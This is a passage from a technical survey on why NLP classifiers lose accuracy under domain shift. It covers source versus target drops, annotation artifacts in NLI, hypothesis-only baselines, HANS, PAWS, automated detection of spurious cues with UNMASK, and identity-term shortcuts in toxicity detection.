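All the losses above are source drops, so they mix a failure to transfer with any difference in difficulty between the two tests. Calderon and colleagues separate these by adding a third score. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST its score on the target domain, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain. Then:

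source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop − target drop = SS − TT

SS − TT is positive when the target domain is harder than the source, meaning that a model trained and tested on the target scores lower than one trained and tested on the source. It does not depend on ST, so it does not measure how well the source model transfers.

In their worked example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its source drop is 15 points on each. But a model trained on B scores 80 on B, while a model trained on C scores only 70 on C. The target drops are therefore 80 − 75 = 5 for B and 70 − 75 = −5 for C. Someone who already has the model trained on A would gain nothing by labeling data from C and training on it.

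The target drop can be negative, meaning that a model trained on another domain outperforms one trained on the target, even though training on the target ought to be the best preparation. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a graduate-level mathematics problem set that includes a few warm-up problems. A model trained on elementary problems can solve the warm-ups, while a model trained only on the graduate set might fail to learn even the basics from such hard material. A negative value can also be noise, especially when the shift has little effect.

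They then fill in the rest of the example, using each domain as both source and target.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| B | A | 95 | −15 | −5 |
| B | C | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| C | A | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| C | B | 75 | −5 | 5 |

The source drop and the target drop both average 2.5 points over all six rows. The two averages must be equal because each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so SS and TT have the same average and the differences in difficulty cancel. Over only the three moves to a harder domain (A to B, A to C and B to C), the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop averages 1.7.

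The move from C to A has the opposite problem. The score rises from 70 to 80, which gives no sign of a fault, but a model trained on A would have scored 10 points higher. Calderon and colleagues call this an unobserved drop. Detecting it requires enough labelled text from the target domain to train a second model, which a team deploying a classifier in a new domain usually lacks.

### What natural shifts cost

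Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven tasks, each with five or six domains of equal training size. They tested 21 models, some finetuned and some prompted, for a total of more than 14,000 shifts. Where possible, they kept the annotation guidelines the same and changed only the topic, for example by moving between genres in MNLI or subjects in SQuAD. They also balanced the labels across domains, which removes most label shift.

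The table shows the F1 scores of the largest finetuned models on the four tasks that involve classification or extraction. In the other three tasks, the model writes text. DeBERTa is a later model related to BERT and RoBERTa.

| Task | Model | Average SS | Average ST | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | RoBERTa-large | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 13.92 | 19.82 |
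| Sentiment | DeBERTa-large | 96.21 | 94.10 | 2.11 | 9.60 | 10.25 |
| NLI | RoBERTa-large | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 | 4.83 | 2.89 |
| NLI | DeBERTa-large | 90.43 | 88.92 | 1.51 | 5.47 | 3.10 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | RoBERTa-large | 73.31 | 49.42 | 23.90 | 35.28 | 32.41 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | DeBERTa-large | 71.98 | 50.19 | 21.80 | 35.54 | 34.49 |
| Question answering | RoBERTa-large | 82.01 | 81.72 | 0.29 | 6.01 | 2.53 |
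| Question answering | DeBERTa-large | 74.54 | 74.10 | 0.44 | 6.29 | 2.72 |

The average drop is small on ordinary sentiment and NLI tasks and close to zero on question answering, but some pairs of training and test domains show much larger drops. In sentiment, RoBERTa-large scored as much as 19.8 points below a model trained on the target domain. Both models were evaluated on the same test, so a harder test cannot explain that gap.

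Aspect-based sentiment is the large exception. The model must classify opinions about particular features, such as a laptop's battery or a restaurant's service, instead of giving the whole text one label. The words for those features change almost completely from laptops to restaurants, which may be why transfer is so poor. But each domain also has only about 2,000 training examples, compared with 50,000 for NLI, and the domains come from several editions of SemEval and from MAMs, a separate dataset designed as a challenge. The 24-point drop may therefore come partly from the kind of differences between datasets that Calderon and colleagues set out to avoid.

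For each finetuned model, Calderon and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in source drop across domain pairs that is explained by SS − TT, the difference in difficulty between the two domains. The average share was 83% for NLI and 75% for question answering, but 34% for sentiment and 27% for aspect-based sentiment. So when the source drop is much larger for one pair of MNLI genres than for another, the usual reason is a difference in how hard the genres are. For the target drop, the share was no more than 14% in any of the four tasks.

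Some of the relationship behind those shares holds by definition, because the source drop equals the target drop plus SS − TT. The shares also describe how drops differ between shifts, not the size of the average drop. Differences in difficulty cancel out of the averages in the table, as they did in the example with A, B and C, so a harder test cannot account for the 1.5 points lost in NLI or the 24 lost in aspect-based sentiment.

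Differences in vocabulary also explain the drop only in some tasks. Calderon and colleagues compared how often the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", appear in each pair of domains. In sentiment, pairs with less similar vocabularies had larger target drops, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.54 in aspect-based sentiment, 0.16 in NLI and 0.02 in question answering. Yet the NLI genres differed more in vocabulary, on average, than the domains of either sentiment task. Perhaps a sentiment classifier relies on particular words for praise and complaint, which vary by product, while the relation between a premise and a hypothesis depends less on what the two sentences are about.

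Larger models had smaller drops here. On sentiment, RoBERTa base lost 3.46 points on average and RoBERTa large lost 2.97. On NLI, they lost 2.63 and 1.48. Hendrycks and colleagues found no such benefit from size in BERT or ALBERT, but they tested only a few shifts per task and measured only the source drop. More training data from the source domain raised scores in both the source and target domains. In the classification tasks, it tended to shrink the worst drops but leave the average drop unchanged.

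The worst drops are also less stable than the averages. During finetuning, average scores settled within a few passes through the training data, while the score on the worst target domain kept fluctuating. The researchers chose their settings using only source data, as anyone facing an unseen domain must, so the size of the worst drop could depend on when training stopped. A small change to training also affected the worst drop more than the average. When Calderon and colleagues froze the vectors that represent individual tokens and finetuned the rest of RoBERTa-base, the average sentiment score in new domains rose by half a point, but the worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0.

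The benchmark's labels are more balanced than those in real text. In their version of SQuAD, Calderon and colleagues fixed the share of questions with no answer in the passage at 20% in every subject. When they restored the natural shares, which run from 5% to 40%, RoBERTa-large's worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. Its average drop barely moved, from 0.29 to 0.47, because moves to subjects with fewer unanswerable questions offset moves to subjects with more.

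### Do challenge sets exaggerate the problem?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that challenge sets make the drop look larger than it usually is. Researchers build these sets to be hard, so SS − TT is likely to be large, and most studies that use them report only the source drop, which includes all of that difference. The same thing happens with the three hard moves in their example, where the source drop averages 15, compared with 2.5 across all the moves. They argue that the drop in natural conditions is generally much milder, and that studies able to report only one of the two measures should report the target drop.

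This seems right as a criticism of how people read challenge sets. Yuan and colleagues kept datasets for BOSS because a model failed on them, so we cannot use BOSS's averages to estimate how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a dataset picked at random.

The difficulty explanation is less secure, because Calderon and colleagues did not measure target drops on challenge sets. Their benchmark contains only natural shifts, and they assume that challenge sets are harder, which needs to be tested for each set. If a model trained on a challenge set scored well on it, the target drop would be large too, and the source model's poor score would be a real failure to transfer. ANLI has 162,865 training examples, so the experiment is possible. The BOSS results don't settle the question, because all the finetuned models were trained on the ID dataset. One result suggests that DynaSent's difficulty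 does not explain the whole drop. Yuan and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with Amazon reviews, without finetuning it, and it scored 77.2% on DynaSent, almost 30 points above the finetuned T5. This evidence is weak, because gpt-3.5-turbo may have seen some of the test datasets during pretraining, as they acknowledge.

Even if challenge sets are as hard as Calderon and colleagues suppose, the results on them still matter in practice, because an average over ordinary text gives each text the same weight, while some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments a day, and 500 of them are abusive comments whose writers have disguised the wording. A filter that is right about 95% of ordinary comments and catches 57% of the disguised ones has an overall accuracy of 94.8%. The disguised comments lower its accuracy by only a fifth of a point, but 215 of them get through.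 Their share can also rise, because people who want to evade a filter can send more of whatever works. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil to imitate malicious users of this kind.

The averages from natural shifts are the better guide for a shop sorting kettle reviews. The score on disguised abuse may matter more to a moderation team, although it doesn't measure the error rate on everyday comments. Calderon and colleagues stress that every task in their benchmark has some severe shifts. They also deliberately kept their shifts simple, and expect larger drops where the guidelines or the proportions of labels change along with the topic.

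### When datasets define the labels differently

Different annotation guidelines can lower a classifier's score even if it handles the new text perfectly well. Suppose the annotators of a target dataset would label 10% of its texts differently from the annotators of the source. A classifier that applied the source's guidelines without a mistake would score 90 on the target. If a model trained on the target scored 93, the target drop would be 3 points. The target drop removes the effect of a harder test but not the effect of different guidelines, because the model trained on the target has learned the target's definitions along with its language.

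The toxicity datasets in BOSS define toxicity differently. Yuan and colleagues reduced each dataset to two labels, toxic and benign. They labelled a Civil Comments text toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5. In HSOL, a collection of tweets, they counted both hate speech and merely offensive language as toxic. In Implicit Hate, also made of tweets, they counted only implicit and explicit hate. A crude insult that expresses no hatred of any group could therefore be toxic in the first two datasets and benign in the third. The model trained on Civil Comments scored 76.0% on HSOL and 63.8% on Implicit Hate. Both datasets consist of tweets, so the medium doesn't explain the 12-point difference. The whole difference may arise because veiled hatred is harder to recognise than open abuse, but the definition of the label could also contribute.

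Sentiment datasets have a similar problem because "neutral" can mean different things. Yuan and colleagues kept Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars and labelled the three-star reviews neutral. A three-star review often mixes praise and criticism, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion at all, as in "picking up the new blender on friday". For SST, where each text has a sentiment score between 0 and 1, they divided the scale into fifths and kept the lowest, middle and highest, which discards many borderline cases. IMDb reviews are labelled only positive or negative, so the model's 92.69% there comes from a test without the label whose meaning is most likely to vary. Some of the contrast between IMDb and DynaSent may therefore come from the labels rather than the text.

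Converting labels can also make a test easier. BioNLI and DocNLI have two labels, entailed and not entailed, while MNLI has three. Yuan and colleagues chose not to train on BioNLI and DocNLI because a model could not learn from them to tell contradiction from neutral. A model trained on MNLI and tested on them doesn't have to make that distinction, provided the scoring counts both answers as "not entailed". This may be one reason why the MNLI-trained model scored 77.6% on BioNLI's biomedical abstracts and 75.7% on DocNLI's long documents, even though these texts look much further from MNLI than WANLI's do.

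Calderon and colleagues avoided most differences in label definitions in NLI by taking all their domains from MNLI, and the average drop there was about 1.5 points. Transfers between separately built NLI datasets have often produced much larger drops. This comparison can't isolate the effect of label definitions, because MNLI genres also share an annotation procedure and perhaps the accidental patterns it leaves in the data. A direct check would be to have annotators relabel a sample of the target texts under the source's guidelines, then score the same model against both sets of labels. The closest thing to this check is the filtering of AdvCivil, a set of altered texts from Civil Comments. Three annotators removed texts whose labels no longer fitted or that no longer made sense. A change in the definition of toxicity is therefore unlikely to explain the 30 points that the model lost there.

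## Which superficial features have classifiers been shown to use?

A classifier can lose accuracy in a new domain even when the test is no harder and the labels mean the same thing. A common explanation is that it has learned spurious features. Suppose most of the training hypotheses that contain "nobody" are contradictions. A classifier can then lower its training loss by associating "nobody" with contradiction, but it will make mistakes where people use the word differently. This explanation holds only if the training data contain such a feature and the finetuned classifier relies on it, and the earliest evidence was only about the data.

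### Guessing the label from half the input

An NLI label describes how a premise and a hypothesis relate, but a classifier can predict many labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words, without giving it any premises. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3% and 35.4%.

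Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a BiLSTM in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, the model was more accurate than always predicting the most common label. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them for a given premise | 69.0% | 34.3% |
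| MNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them for a given premise | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A pronoun in the premise replaced by a right or wrong noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains are largest where people wrote the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. On SICK, the classifier learned nothing useful from the hypotheses and gave every pair the same label. SICK's narrower notion of contradiction is one reason why models trained on SNLI or MNLI did so badly on it in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, and the lack of cues in its hypotheses may be another.

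To find the words that gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

If a word is equally common under all three labels, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 and the PMI is 0. If a word occurs only in contradictions, which make up about a third of the pairs, the ratio is about 3. Adding 100 to every count kept very rare words from topping the list by chance. In SNLI, "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, "tall", "sad" and "favorite" with neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction. In MNLI, "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction.

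These words reflect how SNLI's crowdworkers wrote their sentences. Each worker saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, so a dog becomes an animal and a beach becomes "outdoors". For the neutral sentence, people added a plausible detail or a purpose. For the false one, they added a negation or something that clashes with most captions. Sleeping rules out nearly any activity, and a cat could replace the dogs that appear in so many of the photos. The instructions may have encouraged these strategies. Their worked example used a caption about two dogs running through a field. It gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and had puppies running "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

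The same habits affected the length of hypotheses. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, so some workers seem to have written a true sentence just by deleting words from the caption. Even the most informative words are uncommon, so the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier must come from many small cues.

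*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by three language models instead of crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on the other models' data than on SNLI, which may mean that different language models leave similar artifacts.

### Does a classifier that reads both sentences use the cue?

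Gururangan and colleagues also argued that the leading NLI models relied heavily on these artifacts. They divided each test set into easy examples, which fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard examples, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best models before BERT, read both sentences and scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples but 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

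This supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew. FastText gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that only repeated its guesses would score zero on them. DIIN got nearly three quarters right, so it must have used something else. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

The more general objection is that a hypothesis-only classifier and a normal one are different models, trained on different inputs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that the hypothesis-only model's score shows that the dataset contains a cue, but not that a classifier trained on both sentences uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make the same point with a thought experiment. A student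 who sees only half of each question can only learn to cheat, but might learn to answer properly if given the whole question.

Giving a normal classifier the wrong premise can show whether it uses the premise at all. Elazar and colleagues took pairs that a finetuned model had labelled entailment or contradiction, kept the hypothesis, and replaced the premise with one drawn at random from another pair. Two unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral. The researchers checked 50 such MNLI pairs by hand and found that the label should have changed in every one. They then counted how often the model's prediction changed.

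Models finetuned on MNLI often kept a prediction of entailment or contradiction after the premise was swapped for one unrelated to the hypothesis. DeBERTa-large, which had 91.3% accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, changed its prediction for 68.6% of the swapped pairs and kept it for the other 31.4%. Across the 12 models finetuned on MNLI, the share of changed predictions ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. On RTE, a two-label NLI dataset in which the hypothesis alone reveals much less about the label, it was at least 97%.

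So some classifiers rely on the hypothesis, but a high partial-input score doesn't reliably show which ones. On three question answering datasets, models that saw only part of the input also scored 32 to 71 points higher than always guessing the most common answer. Yet models finetuned on the full input of those datasets changed more than 95% of their predictions after a swap.

The swap test also has a weakness. Crowdworkers wrote each MNLI hypothesis for its premise, so the training data contains few pairs as unrelated as those a random swap produces. A classifier could compare the two sentences when they share a topic and use the hypothesis alone when they don't. Elazar and colleagues found that adding swapped pairs to T5-large's training data raised its score on the swap test from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its accuracy on MNLI, which is consistent with this explanation.

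### Small edits that change the label

Srikanth and Rudinger avoided unrelated pairs by rewriting the premise. They picked SNLI examples that a shallow model could label correctly, either a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis or a model that counted short word sequences in both sentences. They kept each hypothesis and edited the premise so that a different label was correct. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, and in the edited premise, she is sitting on it in the middle of the Sahara. One of them wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended label.

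They then tested a RoBERTa model that had been finetuned on complete SNLI pairs and had scored 91% on the ordinary test set. The table shows its accuracy on the 300 edited pairs, 50 for each change of label.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
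| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa's average accuracy on the edited examples is 73%, a fall of 18 points. The edits may have lowered its accuracy by more than that, because it probably scored above 91% on these examples before the edits. But a classifier that relied on the hypothesis alone would have mislabeled nearly all the edited examples, and the model that counted word sequences scored only 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that RoBERTa had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts.

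That seems right for five of the six rows. The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time. With 50 examples, sampling error is about 14 points in either direction, too little to explain the gap between this row and the others. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long and contain added details, so a model that had learned to associate such details with neutral would fail in this way. These could also be the hardest edits, since the new premise has to support every detail in the hypothesis.

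In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, and to change the labels of SNLI pairs, with as few edits as possible. A BiLSTM that they trained on about 1,700 original hypotheses alone scored 72.2% on other original pairs but 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise, where the correct label had changed but the model's input had not. The drop confirms that the hypothesis cue is spurious, because it stops working once someone changes the premise. Like the earlier partial-input tests, this result is not evidence about classifiers that take both sentences as input.

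A contrast set is a similar collection in which experts make the edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses one that Gardner and colleagues built from IMDb's test reviews. A sentiment classifier that gives the original review and its revised version the same label must be responding to something they share, but the error alone isn't enough to tell what it is. It could be, for example, an actor's name or praise that the editor left in.

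Edited text can also be unusual in ways unrelated to the label. Kaushik and colleagues finetuned BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time. Some of a classifier's errors on revised reviews may therefore come from unfamiliar wording.

### Sentences that share their words

A classifier can pass the premise-swapping test by using another shortcut, treating shared words as proof of entailment. Two random sentences share few words, so the classifier will correctly label them neutral. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to expose this shortcut. They defined three rules that an NLI classifier might follow, each a special case of the one before.

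The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".

The subsequence heuristic applies only when the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.

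The constituent heuristic is narrower still, since the run of words must also form a complete grammatical unit. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but leaves open whether the artist slept.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as an unlikely event. For pairs that depended on particular verb constructions, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each of those constructions in MNLI's training data. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

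They finetuned BERT Base on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and got these accuracies on HANS.

| Heuristic | Pairs that are entailments | Pairs that are not |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT's average over the six groups is 55%, close to chance, because it answered "entailment" almost every time, as did three older models. This also makes it unlikely that the template sentences were merely too strange or too hard, because a model that failed for that reason would be expected to make errors on both entailments and non-entailments. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI and scored 76% on it, but their accuracy was about the same on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%). Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

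BERT's errors don't follow the three rules exactly. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and about half of those in which the hypothesis was a clause that followed "if" or "unless" in the premise. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", it rejected none. A general tendency to treat similar sentences as entailment, with some learned exceptions, fits these results at least as well as three separate rules do.

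MNLI's training data contains few examples that would teach a model not to rely on the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs in which the heuristic gives the right answer and 261, less than 0.1% of the training set, in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. If pairs that contradict the heuristic are as rare in the MNLI test set, a classifier that gets all of them wrong will lose almost no accuracy there.

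The objection to partial-input tests doesn't apply to HANS, because the classifier receives both sentences in full. Like any challenge set, though, HANS doesn't measure how often ordinary text triggers the weakness. Scores on it also vary between training runs of the same model.

Paraphrase classifiers have the same weakness. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains more than 400,000 pairs of questions, pairs with many words in common are usually paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset in which such pairs often have different meanings. They made some pairs by swapping words within sentences, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", and others by translating sentences into another language and back. People then judged all the pairs. The best models trained on existing datasets had an accuracy below 40% on this dataset,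 which rose to 85% when PAWS examples were added to their training data.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT's accuracy was about 91.3% on QQP but 32.2% on the 677 PAWS pairs made from QQP questions. Random guessing between two labels would score 50%, so BERT's errors were systematic. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) compares BERT with a method that only measures how many words and word pairs two questions share. BERT scored 32.9% and the simple method 28.2%.

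The simple method almost certainly labelled every pair a paraphrase. A classifier that does this has an accuracy equal to the share of true paraphrases, p, and an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). With p = 0.2821, F1 is 44.01%, exactly as the paper reports. If so, 191 of the 677 pairs were real paraphrases. BERT, with full access to word order, did less than five points better than the simple method, while rejecting every pair would have given 72% accuracy.

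### Removing the cue and keeping the label

In all these tests, researchers started from a feature they already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for features and separately tests whether a classifier uses the ones it finds. Although the paper appeared in August 2026, the classifiers it tests, BERT Base and RoBERTa Base, date from 2018 and 2019.

The first step is to find superficial patterns that correlate with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels, and it generated candidate patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For MNLI it generated 625, of which 172 were left after they removed duplicates and faulty code. They ran each remaining pattern on 5,000 labelled examples, kept those associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part,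 and selected the ten that scored best.

They measured each association by an odds ratio. For example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word as when it doesn't. An odds ratio describes the dataset, as a hypothesis-only score does.

The next two steps examine the finetuned classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava took examples in which the pattern is present but is associated with the wrong label, such as entailments with "never" in the hypothesis. They checked whether the classifier predicted the associated label more often on these examples than when the pattern was absent. Both classifiers did so for all ten patterns. But texts that contain a pattern may also differ in other ways, so the pattern itself may not have caused these predictions.

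To rule that out, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. A pattern counted as one the classifier used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Contrast sets use the opposite kind of edit, which changes the label and may leave any spurious cue in place.

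They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
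| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The search recovered the cues that researchers had found by hand in 2018 and 2019. It also suggests that the strength of a cue's correlation in the data is a poor guide to its effect on a classifier. Pairs that share more than two words are entailments only 39% of the time, which makes this cue weakly informative, but removing it had the largest effect on BERT.

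The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a feature, though they cite it as proof. BERT's probability fell by almost as much as it did for negation words, but the test had only 27 examples, compared with 421 for negation. By their own calculation, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it does not settle whether BERT uses the pattern. The row above supports their claim better, because the same 78 edits that shifted BERT's output by nearly 7 points barely changed RoBERTa's.

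The sizes of the shifts are less certain than their direction. Reducing the overlap between two sentences to two words requires rewriting much of at least one of them, and when several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper bound on the effect of its pattern. Imperfect edits could also inflate the figures. In an audit of 50 edited NLI pairs, a human reviewer judged that five no longer clearly had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a classifier correctly lowered its probability for the original label from near 100% to near zero on a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by almost 10 points without any shortcut. The reviewer considered the five cases borderline, so the real distortion is probably smaller. It also can't explain why BERT reacted to some patterns and RoBERTa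 did not, because both classifiers saw the same edits.

### Identity terms and words of praise

In toxicity detection, a classifier may treat any mention of Muslims or gay people as a sign of toxicity, because comments that mention them are more often abusive. It may then flag harmless comments that mention them. This could explain why DistilBERT did so badly on some of the groups of comments that Koh and colleagues defined by identity and label, but a low score on one group of comments doesn't show which features the classifier used.

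The edits in *UNMASK* provide more direct evidence. Of the ten patterns that the search selected on Civil Comments, six contain identity terms, although GPT-4o had no information about which groups the dataset's makers had annotated. In one of three training runs, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as typical, removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 48.5 points, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49.4, and removing religious terms lowered it by 43.0. These figures are again upper bounds, because GPT-4o also removed any other listed patterns in the comment. All the identity patterns still passed a stricter test on BERT, in which GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the rest.

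Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, 66.8 points. Calling that a shortcut is questionable, since an insult is much of what makes a comment toxic. A program can find a pattern and measure its effect on a classifier, but a person has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

Better pretraining seems to weaken some shortcuts but not others. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS after plain finetuning on MNLI, while BERT scored about 52%. But on Civil Comments, RoBERTa's accuracy in the worst group was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%. One possible reason is that pretraining teaches a model a lot about word order and grammar, while the link between identity terms and abuse appears in much online text.

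The same procedure did not confirm that BERT used any superficial features for sentiment. The search found words such as "superb" and "terrible" that were strongly associated with the labels in SST-2 and IMDb. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDb had enough examples to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because words of praise and complaint are part of what the task measures. The result is tentative because they trained only one model, once.

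It also doesn't mean that BERT ignores such words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost "superb" presumably kept other praise or gained a synonym, and BERT could rely on that instead. An edited film review still uses film-review vocabulary, whereas a change of domain can replace many words of praise at once. The result is therefore compatible with the link Calderon and colleagues found between vocabulary and lost accuracy in sentiment classification.

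## What makes a feature spurious, and why does training favour it?

Whether a classifier should rely on an insult such as "idiot" depends on what "spurious" means. A spurious feature is the opposite of a core feature, which is relevant to the label in every domain where the task is posed. A single dataset can't show which features are core, because it only shows which features predict its own labels. Researchers have therefore proposed stricter definitions, but they disagree about whether words such as "amazing" and "not" are spurious.

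### Is every predictive word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so with two labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue that understanding language is such a task, because context can reverse the contribution of any word. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. By this definition, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact.

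The definition leads to a statistical test. Suppose a word occurs n times in a dataset and a share p of those occurrences have one particular label. If the word carried no information, the expected share would be p₀. The test measures the distance between the two in units of chance variation:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If a word occurs 900 times in an NLI dataset with three equally common labels, and 40% of those occurrences are in entailments, then p₀ is 1/3, the denominator is 0.0157, and z is 0.0667/0.0157, or about 4.2. That is well above the 2.3 required for a single test at the 1% level. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, and at that level about 280 of them would be flagged by chance alone. They therefore divided the 1% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 5.0, so this word would not count as an artifact. It would count if it occurred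 1,250 times with the same 40% share.

When the labels are balanced, the PMI scores that Gururangan and colleagues used depend only on the share. The z-test also takes frequency into account, so it picks out common words that are only slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to", which had the highest z for neutral in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues tested whether such associations affect a classifier by giving one-word inputs to ALBERT finetuned on SNLI. The model's average probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

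Collecting more data in the same way does not remove an artifact. Suppose a word is equally common with two labels in the text writers start from, but they discard a fraction r of the examples that pair it with one label. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the probability of the other label is 1/(2 − r), which is 56% when r is 0.2. Writing more examples does not change this probability, but z keeps growing with n.

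For the same reason, a high z is strong evidence that a correlation exists but a poor measure of how much harm it does. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on "amazing" is useful to anyone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately. Their definition is better suited to testing linguistic competence than to sorting reviews for a business.

### Pizza is not like "amazing"

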